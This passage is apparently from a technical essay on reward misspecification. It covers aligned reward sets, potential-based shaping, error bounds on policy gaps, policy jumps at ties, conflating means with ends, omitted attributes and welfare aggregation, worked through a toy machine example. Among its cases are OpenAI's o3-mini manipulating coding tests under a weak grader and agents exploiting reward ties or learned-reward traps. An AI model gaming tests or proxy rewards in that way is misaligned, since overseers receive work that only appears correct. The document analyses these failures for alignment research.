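The machine's rewards depend on actions, so here we need the version with $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$. Let $R'$ pay $c$ for careful, $q$ for quick and $k$ for the shortcut in W, $r$ for repair and $i$ for idling in X, and $b$ for anything in B. The policy that is careful in W and repairs in X then has values of $10c$ in W, $r + 9c$ in X and $10b$ in B. It is optimal under $R'$ exactly when

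$$q \le c, \qquad k + 9b \le 10c, \qquad i \le 0.1r + 0.9c.$$

Very different tables satisfy these conditions. One gives a reward of 1 for careful and 0 for everything else. Another gives 1 for both careful and quick and otherwise copies the original. The careful policy is optimal under the second table, but so is "always quick", whose gap under $R$ is 1, so being optimal under the proxy doesn't guarantee the right behaviour.

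The all-zero reward function, the extreme case, turns all three conditions into $0 \le 0$, so it belongs to the consistent reward set of every policy. As Brown and colleagues note, calling an agent "rational" therefore places no restriction on its policy unless we know something about its reward function. An agent that optimises the all-zero reward has no reason to avoid the shortcut, and its gap can be as large as 8.

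Brown and colleagues therefore define a smaller set, the *aligned reward set*:

$$\mathrm{ARS}(R) = \{R' \mid \mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)\}.$$

For the machine, this is the set of tables that satisfy the same three conditions with $<$ in place of $\le$. The wrong actions must be strictly worse under $R'$, because a tie would let the agent choose them. Brown and colleagues also base a test of alignment on strict inequalities of this kind.

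Exact ties matter in practice. Numbers drawn at random almost never tie, but people don't choose rewards at random. A designer who gives a reward of 1 for each finished part, however the agent makes it, has unknowingly created a tie between careful and quick work. Near-ties also cause trouble, since an agent that optimises imperfectly may not detect a difference of one part in a million.

Ng and Russell found a similar difficulty, which they call *degeneracy*, in which many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. They choose one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. If the chosen function makes every other action strictly worse in every state, the observed policy is the only optimal one. An agent that optimises this function is then exactly aligned as long as the person it learned from was acting optimally, even if the function is very different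 from $R$.

### Changing the rewards without changing the gap

A proxy can differ from $R$ in every entry and still be harmless. For example, positive scaling changes the size of other gaps but leaves a gap of zero at zero. The numerical distance between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to whether they agree. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which introduces a series of posts on how to specify goals for AI systems, notes that two functions can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies alike, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders. If we multiply the machine's table by 0.001 and then reverse all the signs, the reversal changes no entry by more than 0.004, but the best policy under the reversed table is to take the shortcut at once.

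Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a less obvious kind of harmless change, *potential-based shaping*. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards during training to guide it. In the potential-based version, the designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and pays the agent for the change in potential from one state to the next:

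$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

These extra payments cancel along any path. The potential of each state after the first enters the discounted sum twice, with opposite signs: once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state is left, so for every policy $\pi$, calculating its value from $R'$ gives

$$V^\pi_{R'}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

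The shift lowers every policy's value by the same amount, including the optimal policy's, so the gaps don't change. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. The increase of 9 in the earlier example corresponds to a potential of −90.

If the machine has a potential of 5 in W and 0 in B and X, a careful run gives a reward of $1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 5 = 0.5$, a quick run gives 0.4, and the shortcut gives $2 + 0 - 5 = -3$. The optimal value in W falls from 10 to 5. One quick run followed by careful ones has a value of $0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9$, and the shortcut has a value of −3, so their one-step gaps are still 0.1 and 8.

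| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped, Φ = 5 in W and 0 elsewhere | Shaped, Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | careful | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| W | quick | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| W | shortcut | 2 | −3 | −8 |
| X | repair | −1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| X | idle | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| B | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the potential of each state is its optimal value, and the rewards are the negatives of the one-step gaps. An agent that maximises only its next reward takes the shortcut under the original table but acts optimally under this one, because the shaping has moved all the information about the future into the present reward. Constructing these rewards requires $V^*$, and a designer who already knew $V^*$ would have little need for training.

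Bonuses that don't come from a potential lack this protection, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such bonuses. Suppose a designer adds 0.2 to every quick run to encourage speed. The reward for quick is now 1.1, so the agent always chooses it, and the gap in W is 1. No potential could produce this bonus, because careful and quick both lead from W back to W, and potential-based shaping would add the same amount to both.

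Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless we assume something further about the process, any change other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may lead to a suboptimal policy. If we do know the environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for $R'$ to have the same optimal policies as $R$ in a known environment. There must be a function $\Psi$ that assigns a number to each state, such that

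$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $R$. The function $\Psi$ turns out to be the optimal value function for $R'$. If we keep the machine's original optimal values and leave the rewards for careful, repair and B alone, quick can pay anything below 1, the shortcut anything below 10 and idling anything below 0.8.

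Having the same optimal policies is much weaker agreement than having the same gaps. Suppose the shortcut pays 9.9 under $R'$. The optimal policies haven't changed, so an agent that optimises $R'$ perfectly is exactly aligned. But an agent that takes the shortcut loses only 0.1 under $R'$, compared with 8 under $R$. If its training stops just short of the optimum, $R'$ gives it little reason to prefer an occasional quick run to a wrecked machine. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that, because learning methods often miss the best policy, it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the set of optimal ones.

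### What a principal's choices reveal

An observer who learns a proxy by watching a principal who always chooses careful can't tell whether quick would have done equally well. An optimal policy is *maximally supportive* if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment that includes the results of Skalse and colleagues, shows that two reward functions have the same maximally supportive optimal policies if and only if they have the relation just described through $\Psi$. A demonstrator who uses all the equally good options therefore reveals which actions are tied, and any reward function that fits this behaviour in full is aligned in that environment.

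"In full" includes states the demonstrator never enters. If the principal always starts in W, the observer sees nothing of X. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states are then almost unconstrained, except that they must not give the agent a reason to leave the states the demonstrator visited. For the machine, the condition on idling no longer applies, but $k + 9b < 10c$ still does. A learned table could assign a reward of 5 to idling in X and still be consistent with everything the observer saw. An agent that optimises this table and starts in X idles forever, with a gap of 8.

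Skalse and colleagues also analyse a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta g}$, where $g$ is the action's one-step gap and $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator avoids actions with larger gaps. With $\beta = 1$, this demonstrator chooses careful in W about 52.5% of the time, quick 47.5% and the shortcut 0.02%. An observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate the gaps of 0.1 and 8 from these frequencies, whereas a perfect demonstrator reveals only which gaps are zero. The calculation assumes that people make mistakes according to this formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely match it perfectly.

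A proxy can rank outcomes exactly as the principal does and still lead the agent to choose differently. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the principal, and a proxy values them at 0, 1 and 10, so the two rankings are the same. The agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain, which is worth 1 to both, and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 0.4 to the principal and 2 under the proxy, so the agent will gamble when the principal wouldn't. Skalse and colleagues find that, for this reason, even error-free rankings of single outcomes are too ambiguous whenever chance plays a part. Rankings of gambles determine much more, fixing the reward function up to positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states, and the rewards for transitions that the process can never reach.

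### The same proxy in another environment

$\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ and $\mathrm{OPT}(R')$ both depend on the transition rule and the discount factor, so a reward function can be aligned only in a particular environment. For example, a proxy that copies the machine's table but gives a reward of 5 per step in B is exactly aligned in every state if the shortcut is removed. No action then leads from W or X to B, so the agent runs the machine carefully and repairs it when it is blocked, as it would under $R$. In B, every action is equally good under both tables.

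If the shortcut is restored, the agent breaks the machine at once, and its gap in W is 8. Under the proxy, being in B is worth $5/(1-0.9) = 50$, so the shortcut is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 50 = 47$, compared with 10 for careful runs. The agent has the same objective as before and is just as good at pursuing it. By the condition $k + 9b < 10c$, with the other rewards unchanged, the proxy is safe in this environment as long as its reward per step in B is less than 8/9.

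In the last section, the policy "always quick" stopped being aligned because the machine began to wear out and the policy didn't change. An agent that computes a new policy for each environment avoids this problem only if its reward function is also aligned in the new environment. For a known set of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest requiring $R'$ to satisfy the conditions for all of them.

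Even an improvement to the environment can expose a bad proxy. Under the table that gives 9.9 for the shortcut, the agent is exactly aligned because breaking the machine loses it slightly more reward than the shortcut gives. Suppose an engineer strengthens the machine so that the shortcut breaks it only half the time. Careful is still best under $R$, since a shortcut followed by careful runs is worth $2 + 0.45 \times 10 = 6.5$. But taking the shortcut every time is worth $9.9/0.55 = 18$ under the proxy and about 3.64 under $R$. The agent therefore switches to always taking the shortcut, and its gap rises from 0 to about 6.36.

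Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the action. Suppose a learning method can determine only the expected reward of each action in the training environment. Then the expected rewards in a new environment could take any value wherever the transition probabilities differ. On the original machine, a quick run never leads to B, so the training data can't constrain the reward the agent learns for a quick run that breaks the machine. Suppose it learns a reward of 1,000. Testing on the original machine can't reveal this error, which has no effect until parts begin to wear and one quick run in ten ends in B. The agent's expected reward for a quick run is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1000 = 100.81$, and it chooses quick whenever it can, with a gap of 5.26.

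Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply if rewards depend only on the state and action. But that restriction doesn't fix the proxy that gives too much reward in B, because its error is in a state the agent couldn't reach before.

Shaping is safe under any transition rule, but only if the designer calculates it with the right discount factor. Suppose an agent receives the shaped rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and −3 as a fixed table, but the discount factor is really 0.4. The principal would now prefer the shortcut (worth 2) to careful runs (worth about 1.67). The agent still prefers careful runs because the added rewards no longer cancel, so its gap is about 0.33.

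### When the agent and the principal perceive different things

Comparing $\mathrm{OPT}(R')$ with $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ assumes that both reward functions refer to the same states. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) studied the case where they don't. They started from the principal-agent problem in economics, where one party has to delegate to another whose interests differ. In their version, the agent is a machine with a limited set of sensors and actions, so it and its user describe the situation in different terms. They identified conditions necessary for trust between the two and proved by construction that a designer can always bring those conditions about.

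Shapiro and Gervasio (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, explain the construction. Let $y$ be the features of the world that determine the user's utility $u(y)$, and let $x$ be the features that the agent perceives and its reward depends on. The two are *structurally aligned* if the agent can affect the user's utility only through $x$. Once $x$ is known, the agent's action $a$ gives no further information about $y$. The designer then sets the agent's reward for each $x$ to the user's expected utility in that situation, $r(x) = \mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid x]$. For any action,

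$$\mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid a] = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid a].$$

The last step requires structural alignment. The agent's expected reward for each action equals the user's expected utility, so the agent chooses the action the user would prefer, even if it never perceives anything the user cares about. Shapiro and Gervasio call this *functional alignment*.

The driving simulation shows how the condition can fail. Its drivers were trained with identical skills but different reward functions. The "airport driver" loses reward only when its speed departs from a target, while the "goldfish driver", which carries an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, loses reward for every change of speed or lane. Suppose the airport driver had to carry the fishbowl. A sudden lane change at constant speed could spill the water without affecting its reward, so no adjustment to how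 it values speed would make it a safe choice. The designer has to add another feature, such as a count of manoeuvres, as a proxy for spilled water.

Such a repair is always possible, because in the worst case $x$ can include everything the agent observes and does. The action is then part of $x$, so it adds no further information. But the repair can require many judgements. An agent with ten yes-or-no sensors and six actions has 6,144 combinations of observation and action, and somebody would have to assess the user's expected utility for each. Shapiro and Gervasio admit that the task can become very large without good stand-in features.

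In return, they claim, an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the designer knows this before deploying it. This guarantee is weaker than a policy gap of zero. Suppose an agent operates the machine through two buttons and can't see whether the machine is working (W) or blocked (X). The careful button starts a careful run in W and idles in X, and the repair button takes the shortcut in W and repairs in X. Pressing the careful button first loses at least 0.8 utility in X, and pressing the repair button first loses 8 in W, so no policy has a gap of zero in both states. If the machine is more likely to be working than blocked, the agent's best plan is to press the careful button forever. The agent is then doing all it can for the principal, but its gap in X is 8.

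## Whether a nearly correct objective gives a small gap

A proxy can differ from $R$ in every entry and still have the right optimal policies. Usually, though, a designer can only hope to get every entry nearly right. Brown and colleagues prove that this is enough for epsilon-alignment. If $R$ and $R'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every entry, an agent that acts optimally under $R'$ has a policy gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state.

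To prove it, let $d$ be the largest difference between the two tables. Changing every reward by at most $d$ changes the value of any fixed policy by at most $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \cdots = d/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal under $R$, and let $\pi'$ be the agent's policy, which is optimal under $R'$. Then from any state

$$V^{\pi^*}_R \;\le\; V^{\pi^*}_{R'} + \frac{d}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V^{\pi'}_{R'} + \frac{d}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V^{\pi'}_R + \frac{2d}{1-\gamma}.$$

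The first and last steps replace one reward table with the other, and the middle step holds because $\pi'$ is optimal under $R'$. The policy gap is therefore at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 appears because the proxy can both underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the agent's policy. If the agent's policy is only within $\eta$ of the best value under $R'$, the same steps give a bound of $\eta + 2d/(1-\gamma)$.

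The bound cannot be tightened. Suppose a proxy for the machine assigns a reward of 0.949 to a careful run and 0.951 to a quick one, and otherwise matches the table. Both entries are wrong by 0.051, so the bound is 1.02. The agent always chooses quick, and its gap in W is 1. If the proxy assigns exactly 0.95 to both, the error is 0.05 and the bound is 1. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of quick has a gap equal to this bound.

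We can also use the bound to work out how wrong a proxy must be before an agent breaks the machine. Taking the shortcut at once leaves a gap of 8, so at least one entry must be off by 0.4 or more. Errors of 0.4 are enough to make the shortcut look as good as careful runs. If the proxy gives 0.6 for careful, 0.5 for quick, 2.4 for the shortcut and 0.4 per step in B, both are worth 6, and any further error in the same direction makes the agent prefer the shortcut.

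The permitted error shrinks as the horizon grows because ε limits the total gap in value. For ε = 1, the permitted error is 0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so in the second case the designer must know what a careful run is worth to within half a percent. On a per-step scale, the bound is $(1-\gamma)[V^*(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)] \le 2d$ for every $\gamma$.

The proof doesn't use the transition rule, so the same bound holds in every environment with the same rewards and discount factor. A proxy that is close in every entry therefore can't fail just because an engineer changes the machine. The earlier proxy that gave a reward of 5 per step in B did fail in this way, but its error was 5, so the bound allowed a gap of up to 100.

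The size of the error depends on units, so Brown and colleagues recommend rescaling both reward functions to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. Even then, a large error doesn't prove that a proxy is bad, as the shaped table built from $V^*$ shows.

### Jumps in behaviour

As long as every entry is wrong by less than 0.05, careful and repair remain strictly best and the machine's gap is exactly zero. At an error of 0.05, the gap can jump to 1.

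Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses such jumps in general. The optimal state-action values are stable, because they change by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the rewards. If each state has only one optimal action, and this stays true for all nearby reward functions, the optimal policy is stable too. But if two actions tie in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make the agent switch from one to the other. Xu proves this by slightly raising the optimal value of one tied action and using the Bellman equation to find rewards that produce the new values. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most $1+\gamma$ times the amount added.

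For the machine, one proxy might assign 0.951 to careful and 0.949 to quick, and another might assign the reverse. The proxies differ by 0.002, but the first produces a gap of 0 and the second a gap of 1. This is consistent with the bound, which depends on each proxy's distance from $R$, about 0.05 in both cases, rather than on the distance between the proxies. The bound limits how far the gap can jump at any given distance from $R$, and only small jumps are possible close to $R$.

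A jump in behaviour may also leave the principal no worse off. Suppose the principal values careful and quick runs equally, at 1 each. A proxy that assigns 1.001 to quick runs turns an agent that was always careful into one that is always quick, but the principal still gets a value of 1 from each run.

The jump matters when the proxy has a tie that the principal's objective would break. Xu calls an agent that exploits such a tie a "clever slacker". One example is the agent that always chooses quick because every finished part earns it the same reward. Its objective omits the 0.1 deduction for a quick run. Xu's general condition for such a loss is that the agent can reach a state where some action is optimal under the training reward and would also improve on the agent's policy as measured by the missing part of the objective alone.

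Xu uses this to explain why language models trained only for correct answers may ignore a requested format or length. The explanation fits, but Xu is interpreting other people's experiments, and the behaviour could have other causes. Xu also discusses OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned to manipulate the tests in coding tasks when its grader couldn't detect this, but not when a stronger grader penalised it. That case involves more than a tie, because the weak grader gave full reward to work that the principal would have rejected. An error that large is well outside the range in which the bound guarantees a small gap.

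*Entropy regularisation* removes the jumps by giving the agent extra reward for spreading its choices, weighted by a temperature $\alpha$. Its best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes the future bonuses. Xu shows that changing the rewards by at most $d$ shifts the probabilities in any state by a total of at most $d/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the change of 0.002 between the two proxies can shift at most a tenth of the agent's choices.

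The drawback is that a gap remains even when the objective is exactly right. At this temperature, an agent trained on the machine's true table chooses quick about 27% of the time in W, which gives a gap of about 0.27.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines a common mistake, which is to reward the agent for reaching states that are useful only because of what they lead to. It measures how far a proxy $\hat r$ makes this mistake by a *degree of conflation*, β. Apart from positive scaling and an added constant,

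$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

Here $r$ is the true reward of each state. $V_*$ is the state's relative value, the expected total by which rewards from that state onwards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average. The paper uses relative values because it ranks policies by undiscounted average reward per step.

Its example has three states. The *common* state has a reward of 0, the *instrumental* state costs 1, and the *terminal* state has a large reward, $M$. The agent can stay or move in the first two. Moving from the common state succeeds with probability $p$ at each step and leads to the instrumental state. Moving from there leads to the terminal state, and the agent then returns to the common state. (The paper writes $p$ as ε, but it is a property of the environment, unrelated to the tolerance ε used here.)

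The best policy always moves. On average, each cycle takes $1/p$ steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so the average reward is

$$\frac{M-1}{1/p + 2} = \frac{p(M-1)}{1+2p}.$$

The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, for an average of −1.

With $p = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, the best average is about 1.12. Taking the value of the common state as 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal state about 18.9. A little of this value in the proxy is enough to trap the agent:

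| β | Proxy reward, instrumental | Proxy reward, terminal | Proxy average, always moving | Proxy average, staying in instrumental | True average of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.31 | 19.85 | 1.24 | 1.31 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The switch happens at β ≈ 0.126. The terminal state still gives far more reward than the instrumental state, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only about once every 17 steps.

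A much smaller β can have the same effect in a more extreme environment. The paper's proof shows that the agent gets the worst possible average whenever $p < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$. For a conflation of 1%, that means $p$ below 1/300 and $M$ above 90,000.

This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' result because "slight" means something different here. At those limits, a 1% conflation raises the proxy's reward in the instrumental state by almost 900, while the true reward there is −1. The lack of discounting doesn't explain the difference between the results, since the earlier proof also works for averages and limits the loss per step to $2d$.

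Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 shows that both results are right. The error is then about 0.01 and the loss per step about 0.003, well within the limit of 0.02. But 0.003 is also the entire difference between the best and worst policies, because even the best policy seldom reaches the terminal state. Every policy therefore meets the limit, even though the limit is small compared with the largest reward.

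Conflation can arise unintentionally. In a common method of reward learning, a person repeatedly chooses between two short sequences of behaviour, and the learner assumes that each choice reflects only the rewards within the sequences. In the paper's model, the person also considers how promising the final state is, adding its relative value to those rewards. The learned reward is then exactly $V_*$ plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons connect all the states, and the data are unlimited. This is full conflation (β = 1), and the agent stays in the instrumental state whenever $M$ is greater than $(1+p+p^2)/(1-p^2)$, which is only 1.08 for $p = 1/15$. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

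The same kind of feedback would keep optimal policies optimal if people used it to judge how good each *action* is compared with the best one. The learner would then obtain the negatives of the one-step gaps, as in the shaped table built from $V^*$. The paper cites Knox and colleagues (2024) for this point, and they also found that agents did poorly in practice when the learned values were only approximate.

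The trap requires an environment where states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can remain in a state with high value but low reward. The machine doesn't meet the first condition, because an agent can stay in W forever. If we mix the machine's optimal values into its rewards in the same way, careful and repair remain strictly best for every β below 1.

Some video games have both properties. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which the paper describes, an agent trained on a learned reward to play *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to its goal and stayed there. The formal theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and according to the paper, learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

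### Leaving out something the principal values

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it includes but omit other things the principal values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes, each of which the principal wants to increase. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits how high the attributes can jointly be, and each attribute has a minimum. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The agent changes the world continuously until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy without limit if there is no maximum.

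One example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two attributes start at 7, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The agent continues because the proxy is still rising, and it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. Someone who checked the results only before the total peaked would have concluded that the proxy worked.

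The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large when, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Roughly, going too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy, the agent eventually pushes utility down to any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

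Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Each further unit of revenue adds less utility for the resources it uses, until the gain is smaller than the loss from the omitted attributes. Without diminishing returns, the result can fail. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and the constraint limits that same sum, moving resources from one to the other doesn't change utility, so leaving one out of the objective does no harm.

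This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' bound, because omitting an attribute causes a large error wherever that attribute varies a lot. In the recommendation example, proxy and utility agree when diversity and well-being are both 0 and differ by about 14 when both are 7.07. If the omitted attributes can fall without limit, so can utility, but the proxy doesn't reflect the change, so there is no finite $d$ to put into the bound.

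Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. They show that if the proxy is the true utility with the omitted attributes set to those levels, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The second remedy is for the principal to revise the proxy at regular intervals.

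A natural reply is to include every attribute in the proxy, even if the weights are rough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute the principal cares about but may trade them off at different rates than the principal would. They were following a suggestion by Neth (2026), who thought the earlier model covered too few kinds of proxy.

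The agent then always reaches the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible outcomes are bounded, some proxy of this kind lowers the principal's utility to $\eta$ or below if and only if the frontier contains an outcome worth $\eta$ or less to the principal.

In the recommendation example, every feasible outcome whose squared attribute values add up to 100 is on the frontier. The lowest total among these outcomes is 10, which occurs when one attribute, such as revenue, is 10 and the rest are 0. So some proxy that values all four attributes leads to half the best total. No such proxy leads to the worst feasible total, 0, because that outcome isn't on the frontier. If one outcome were best on every attribute, it would be the only outcome on the frontier, and every such proxy would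 lead to it.

### Right in almost every state

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that match the principal's values in nearly all states. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if the principal's expected value falls towards the lowest possible level as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. This must hold for every way of optimising and for any starting probabilities that don't rule out any state.

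They begin with a finite set of states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and suppose that training limits the fraction of states in which the proxy is wrong. If the principal values no state at exactly 1 and doesn't value all states equally, a proxy that is wrong in only one state can be catastrophic. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The principal values the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but assigns 1 to the last is right in three quarters of the states, yet an agent that maximizes it will cause the crash.

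The result is less severe if the principal regards some states as perfect. If the principal assigns at least three different levels of value to states, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. For example, if nine of 100 states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least ten.

The second setting has a continuous range of states, continuous values that reach both 0 and 1, and a more lenient test. The proxy must be within some tolerance of the true value except in a region with a small probability of being sampled. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every true value function, every tolerance and every such probability, as long as the sampling distribution has a density. They construct one by adding a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the principal's worst state and making a few adjustments elsewhere so that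 the function still meets the setting's requirements. If the region where the proxy is badly wrong has a sampling probability of 0.001, a thousand random checks will all miss it more than a third of the time.

If the principal has only one worst state and the sampling instead always picks it, no fully catastrophic proxy passes, but proxies that push the principal's value almost as low still pass.

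These proxies are close to the true values in *most* states, but Brown and colleagues require them to be close in *every* state. At the railway junction, the proxy is wrong about the crash by 1, the largest error the scale allows. Choosing a switch setting is a single decision, so we can set $\gamma = 0$ in the bound. A loss of 0.9 then requires an error of at least 0.45 in some state. In the continuous setting, if we remove the allowance for exceptions, the two functions differ by at most the tolerance everywhere. The state the agent prefers most is then worth at most twice the tolerance less than the best one, so catastrophe is impossible for any tolerance below one half.

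For a reward learned from data, closeness in most states is usually the more realistic description. A learner can measure its errors only where it has data, and a small average error can hide a large error in a rare state, just as a small average gap can hide a large gap. The table that assigned a reward of 5 per step in B would have zero measured error on data from a careful operator.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but add that such proxies aren't necessarily likely. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training can produce. One candidate is a distribution that gives simpler functions higher probability, but the probability of any particular function then depends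 on the language used to measure simplicity.

Their theorems also describe unlimited optimisation. To see how much this matters, we can apply one of their examples of an optimiser to the junction. It starts with equal probabilities for the four settings and multiplies each by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the proxy value and $k$ is the optimising power, then rescales them to add up to 1. The principal's expected value is then:

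| Optimising power $k$ | Optimising the proxy | Optimising the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

A weak optimiser does almost no harm with the bad proxy, and the difference between the two columns is easy to miss at first. If the proxy rated the crash at 0.1 instead of 1, it would be within 0.1 of the true value everywhere. The agent and the principal would then rank the same setting highest, and more optimising power would only make the agent more likely to choose it.

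## Probably approximate alignment with a society's welfare

The definitions so far involve one principal with one reward function. A government serves many people who want different things, so a policy gap is meaningful only after someone has decided how to combine their wishes. This choice makes no difference when there is only one person, because the usual welfare criteria then all reduce to maximising that person's utility, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out.

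In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) extend the criterion to many people. One of their examples is an AI system that sets tax rates and public spending. They object that existing measures count a system as aligned until it misbehaves, which isn't enough when one bad decision could outweigh all the benefits. They want a guarantee before the system acts, which requires a numerical definition of what the society wants and a model that predicts the effects of each action.

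### The social Markov decision process

Each of $N$ people has a utility function $u_i(s)$, a number for how satisfied that person is in state $s$. All utilities lie between $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$, with $U_{\min}$ above zero. A *power mean* combines them into one number:

$$M_q(s) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(s)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The lower $q$ is, the more weight the worst-off people get. Setting $q = 1$ gives the ordinary average (the *utilitarian* rule). The limit as $q$ approaches 0 is the geometric mean (the *Nash* rule), and the limit as $q$ goes to $-\infty$ is the smallest utility in the society (the *egalitarian* rule).

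The reward for an action is the expected welfare of the next state:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_q(s').$$

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the result a *social Markov decision process*. It is mathematically an ordinary Markov decision process, so everything proved about the policy gap still holds. $V^\pi(s)$ is now the society's expected discounted future welfare. By their definition, an agent is aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise this quantity.

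Which agents are aligned can depend on the choice of $q$. Suppose one action gives two people utilities of 1 and 9 at every step, and another gives each of them 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant difference of 1 per step adds up to a discounted gap of 10.

| Rule | Welfare per step, 1 and 9 | Welfare per step, 4 and 4 | Gap, always 1 and 9 | Gap, always 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian ($q=1$) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
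| Nash ($q=0$) | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Egalitarian ($q=-\infty$) | 1 | 4 | 30 | 0 |

An agent that always chooses the unequal action is exactly aligned under the utilitarian rule and as badly aligned as possible under the other two. The two actions tie at $q = 1/2$. If the principals can't agree on a rule but accept ε = 10, the equal action meets that tolerance under all three.

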